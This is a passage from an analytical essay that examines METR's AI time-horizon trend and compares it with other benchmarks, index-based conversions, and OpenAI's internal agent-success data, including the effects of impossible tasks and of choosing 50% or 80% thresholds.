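|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (196 days) | 6.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | 7.4 hours | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 (89 days) | 8.8 hours | 114 hours |

Cotra's original median is close to the oldest trend, and the revised guess is close to the newest. Both trends already existed in January, so extrapolating from different past years is enough to explain the revision, without any new acceleration in 2026.

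METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all three predictions for February, so the measurement could not settle the choice between them. The interval also contains Cotra's 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles for December. The number of long tasks solved was more informative because it didn't depend on extending a curve, but Opus 4.6 reliably solved only four of them.

A task suite near its ceiling can still show that a forecast was too low. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, apparently passing Cotra's 20th percentile over seven months before the forecast date. But that result could not show whether the horizon had passed 24 or 40 hours, or disprove a forecast of 100 hours.

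If the best models' success on week-long tasks in November means a horizon of 40 hours, the horizon reached Cotra's 80th percentile six weeks early. But if those tasks take only two thirds of their estimated time, the horizon was about 27 hours and the January median was nearly right. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by naming the suite in advance and predicting how many of its longest tasks a model will pass, since counting passes doesn't require a fitted curve or exact task lengths.

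## Whether other measures show the same trend

METR built both extensions with the same method, so they can't show whether that method produces the slope. Measures that other people built from different tasks are a better check. If several of them give the same slope, it is unlikely to be an artifact of the suites, because every suite would have to bias the slope by the same amount.

Agreement can't reveal an error that all the instruments share, though. Suppose that the logarithm of the horizon on instrument i rises each year by

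g + s + eᵢ

where g is the growth in models' ability to do real work, s is an error common to all the instruments, and eᵢ is an error peculiar to instrument i. Subtracting one instrument's slope from another's leaves eᵢ − eⱼ, and s drops out. Two suites can therefore agree perfectly while both are too steep.

Automatic scoring is the most likely source of such an error, because developers train models on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. If models improve faster on checkable tasks than on others, every automatically scored suite will overstate the general pace of improvement.

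### Human hours on other tasks

Researchers can calculate a time horizon for any set of tasks once they know roughly how long the tasks take people. The results so far are:

| Tasks | Level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suites, models since 2023 | about 5 hours in November 2025 | 4.3 to 5.4 months |
| WeirdML | almost 4 times METR's | about 5 months |
| Science questions, mathematics and competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more in mid-2025 | 2 to 6 months |
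| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning | similar to software and reasoning |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions answered without written reasoning | about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 | about 12 months |

The middle four rows other than WeirdML's come from METR's 2025 study of other domains, and the last row comes from a separate project. METR says its study shows similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The self-driving result is an exception, so measuring progress in human time evidently doesn't make every trend line double every few months.

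WeirdML is the most useful comparison for the slope, because recent training has not targeted its conditions. Its doubling time falls between METR's two figures for models released since 2023. Time horizons on WeirdML are four times as long as on METR's suite, a difference of two doublings, so models reach any given horizon about ten months earlier on WeirdML. The level of WeirdML's horizons is uncertain because its human times are estimates. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, so the benchmark supports only the five-month pace and not the faster pace of 3.6 months.

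Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks, 70 days compared with 104, but errors in the benchmark's time estimates made that trend steeper. The comparison therefore confirms that growth was rapid in 2024 but provides little evidence about the exact rate.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT) before answering. The aim was to find out how much planning a model could do that developers cannot read. The time horizon without CoT had doubled about once a year since 2019, compared with every 6.4 months on METR's suites.

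Counting back seven doublings from GPT-5.5's three minutes gives a little over one second in 2019, roughly where METR's line also starts. The two lines now differ by a factor of more than 200. The tasks differ, so part of that gap may be unrelated to reasoning. Still, the gap suggests that much of METR's slope comes from models using written reasoning and tools to work for longer. That is a real improvement in what models can do, and it could speed up or slow down independently of how well they answer immediately.

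### When people judge the work

All of these measures use automatic scoring or something close to it. METR's own suite gives a first hint of how models do on less tidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated its tasks for features that make real work messy, such as novel situations or irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. However, even the messier tasks could be scored automatically.

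In a 2025 follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real open-source projects and then reviewed the work as a whole. The code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge, because it lacked its own tests or documentation or ignored the project's formatting. Fixing a solution that had passed would have taken a developer roughly half an hour. In a later review of solutions to SWE-bench problems, maintainers would have rejected only about half of those that passed the tests, because of poor code quality or violations of the project's conventions.

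Rejections like these can shorten a horizon enormously. If maintainers reject a share r of passing solutions at every task length, the 50% horizon shrinks by the factor

(1 − 2r)^(1/β)

which is the formula for cheating that counts as failure. With a β of 0.6, a rejection rate of 25% cuts the horizon to a third and a rate of 40% cuts it to 7%. At 50% the model has no 50% horizon at all, because even on the easiest tasks maintainers accept only half of its work. Maintainers reject some code by human contributors too, so this overstates how far models fall short of people.

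The slope of the trend for mergeable code depends on whether the rejection rate, r, is changing. If r fell from 40% to 25% over a year, the horizon for mergeable code would grow by 2.2 more doublings that year than the horizon for code that passes tests. If developers trained models harder on passing tests and r rose, the mergeable horizon would grow more slowly than the other. METR's follow-up covers only 18 attempts by a single model, so it can't show whether r is rising or falling.

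In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that no test can score. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, called the new tasks a welcome change and was not surprised by the results.

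Models are clearly weak at judgment tasks, but they have improved. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A count of useful designs would show no progress over that year, although the judges' categories show some. Neither result gives a doubling time, because nobody knows how many doublings separate the two categories. The judgment tasks therefore don't settle whether s, the shared error, is large.

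### Turning index points into hours

METR has measured only some models, and analysts often estimate the rest from other benchmarks. They take models that have both an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score E and a METR horizon h, and fit a straight line:

log₂ h = a + E/k

Here k is the number of ECI points per doubling. An untested model's index score then gives its estimated horizon in hours.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are enough to show how this works. They are about 24 points apart on the ECI. On TH1.1 their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a gain of 5.9 doublings, so k is about 4. On TH1.0 the horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, which makes k about 5. Extending both lines to newer models gives:

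| Model | ECI | Estimate from TH1.0 | Estimate from TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 20 hours | 55 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 59 hours | 218 hours |

The choice of suite alone changes the second estimate by a factor of 3.7. Basing the conversion on more models would reduce the effect of individual models' errors, but the result would still depend on the choice of suite. All four estimates are above 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement on TH1.1, and three are longer than the suite's longest task. At those lengths, the conversion depends on the assumption that the straight line continues.

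There is some evidence that the relationship between the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon has changed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the ECI's growth rate rose by 90%, while the horizon's rose by only 40%. If both estimates are right, each doubling of the horizon now takes about a third more ECI points than before, and a line fitted to older models to predict horizon from ECI overestimates the horizons of new ones.

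New benchmark results can also change a conversion quickly. In February 2026 a forecaster fitted such a line to eight models to predict the horizons of two new ones, and it put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, which made one benchmark look easier and another harder. The refitted line put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead. The forecaster had distrusted the original result, and their own guess for Opus 4.6 was 8.7 hours. METR soon measured it at about 12.

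An index converted to hours can't independently support METR's trend, because the hours come from METR's measurements. It is useful for estimating the horizon of a model METR hasn't tested, as long as that horizon falls within the range METR has measured for other models.

### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses such conversions to argue that the trend lines badly mislead people about AI at work. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI agents. All the horizons are for 80% success.

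| Estimate | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI, same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027*, an influential forecast | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Converted from the ECI, best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The proposed explanation is that benchmarks select for tasks with a clear right answer, which are rare in real work.

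This is the best challenge yet to the usual reading of METR's chart. The data come from work that people wanted done, rather than tasks chosen for being easy to score, and two companies' figures support the same conclusion. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half at the pace METR reported in November. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on those in METR's original suite. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are being automated.

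The largest ratios are much less reliable than the smaller ones. The ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's internal horizon with that of the best model anywhere, and matching the models reduces it to 33. The 26.7-hour horizon also looks too long. METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes in February 2026, so the frontier horizon would have had to double every 46 days to reach 26.7 hours by September. METR's trends for models since 2023 and since 2024 would instead give between 3.5 and 6 hours, about 18 to 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. One of the objections Naam answers is distrust of the ECI conversion, but the gap is still large without it.

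Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with estimates for those same models. Naam has little data on Anthropic and criticizes it for publishing so little. Even METR, which saw the internal evidence, reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### What OpenAI counts as success

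METR and OpenAI use the same name for different measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains the company's method. An AI agent reads records of researchers' sessions, decides whether each task succeeded, and groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It continued the series with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

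| | METR (TH1.1) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | a fixed set | whatever researchers ask for that month |
| Instructions | complete from the start | often added to during the session |
| Task length | mostly timed, by people new to the project | estimated |
| Success | passes a test or reaches a target score | an AI agent's verdict on the session |
| Human help | none | common, so OpenAI reports success without it separately |

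METR and OpenAI may be timing different people, which could explain much of the gap in level. METR measures horizons in contractors' hours, and on problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the code, OpenAI would label the same work as 5 to 18 times shorter. Adjusting for that difference alone would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

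OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions rescue a failing agent, but others supply a detail that METR would have written into the instructions, or tell the agent that the researcher now wants something else. Counting all of them as failures makes the agents look worse than they would if the instructions had been complete.

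The mix of tasks matters as much as the definition. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but failed in 75% when writing complex inference code, which runs finished models. If both kinds of task were equally long and β were 0.66, a typical value for these data, the horizon for monitoring would be about 39 times that for inference code. The horizons for two kinds of work inside one company can thus differ by as much as Naam's internal and converted horizons do.

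### Impossible tasks and the 80% mark

METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but a company's records of everyday work include some impossible requests. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get a result from an idea that turns out to be wrong.

If a share u of tasks is impossible at every length, the highest achievable success rate is 1 − u. Setting (1 − u)p equal to the chosen success rate q gives the factor by which the horizon shrinks:

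((1 − q − u)/(1 − q))^(1/β)

For a β of 0.66, the effect at the two usual success rates is:

| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon too short by | 50% horizon too short by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 15% | 8 times | 1.7 times |
| 18% | 33 times | 2 times |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | 2.2 times |

If 18% of internal requests were impossible, that alone would explain Naam's factor of 33. The real share is hard to guess, and OpenAI removes some doubtful cases by excluding uncertain outcomes, but even 10% would explain a factor of almost three. Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect, because an hour-long task labelled as five minutes can add a failure where the agent should almost always succeed. An 80% horizon from messy records is therefore a poor measure of level, and the 50% horizon is safer for comparisons.

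Naam's choice of 80% is still defensible. Someone who hands over a task cares how often it gets done, and an agent that fails because the request made no sense has still used up time. But this reasoning is about how useful agents are at work, while METR's trend line measures what they can do when the task is possible and clearly described.

### Level or slope

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI found that agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks without human intervention in March and 46% in October. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

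Placing each group at the middle of its range on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives two points for each month, enough to fit METR's curve. The steepness β is 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October. That drop might be real or just noise in the four percentages, so the table shows results using each month's β and using the average of the two.

| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
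| 50%, separate β | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 50%, same β | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80%, separate β | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80%, same β | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The 50% time horizon on OpenAI's real work doubled every 3.5 to 5 months, about as fast as METR's. This is probably the best evidence so far that the growth rate isn't purely a product of tidy, automatically scored tasks. But the horizon on OpenAI's work is much shorter. If the week-long tasks that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra mean a 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's new suite, that horizon is 16 to 18 times OpenAI's internal figure, a gap of about four doublings.

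The same four percentages are compatible with either rapid growth or almost none in the 80% horizon. Both groups of tasks are far longer than that horizon, so the estimate depends entirely on whether the curve flattened. Naam's finding of slow growth is consistent with the version that uses separate values of β. If the finding is right, agents are getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, and METR's statement that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar would not hold for real work.

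Impossible tasks could produce part of that pattern too. As agents improve, their success rates on both groups approach the same limit, so a fitted curve that ignores the limit becomes flatter and its 80% point lags behind. The period is also short. METR's trend predicts only about one doubling between June and October, and a modest change in the requests could hide it. OpenAI says its researchers delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on. The records understate how fast the agents improved if tasks within each group also became harder, but overstate it if researchers instead learned which requests agents handle well.

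Naam's data give serious reason to doubt the level of METR's trend line, at least for anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of an employee's ordinary work. They don't yet give reason to doubt the slope at 50% success. They do give some reason to doubt it at 80%, but four months of data can't settle the question when the requests changed over that time. OpenAI could test it by saving a few hundred past requests, removing the impossible ones, and giving the same set to the agents it used in March and in October.
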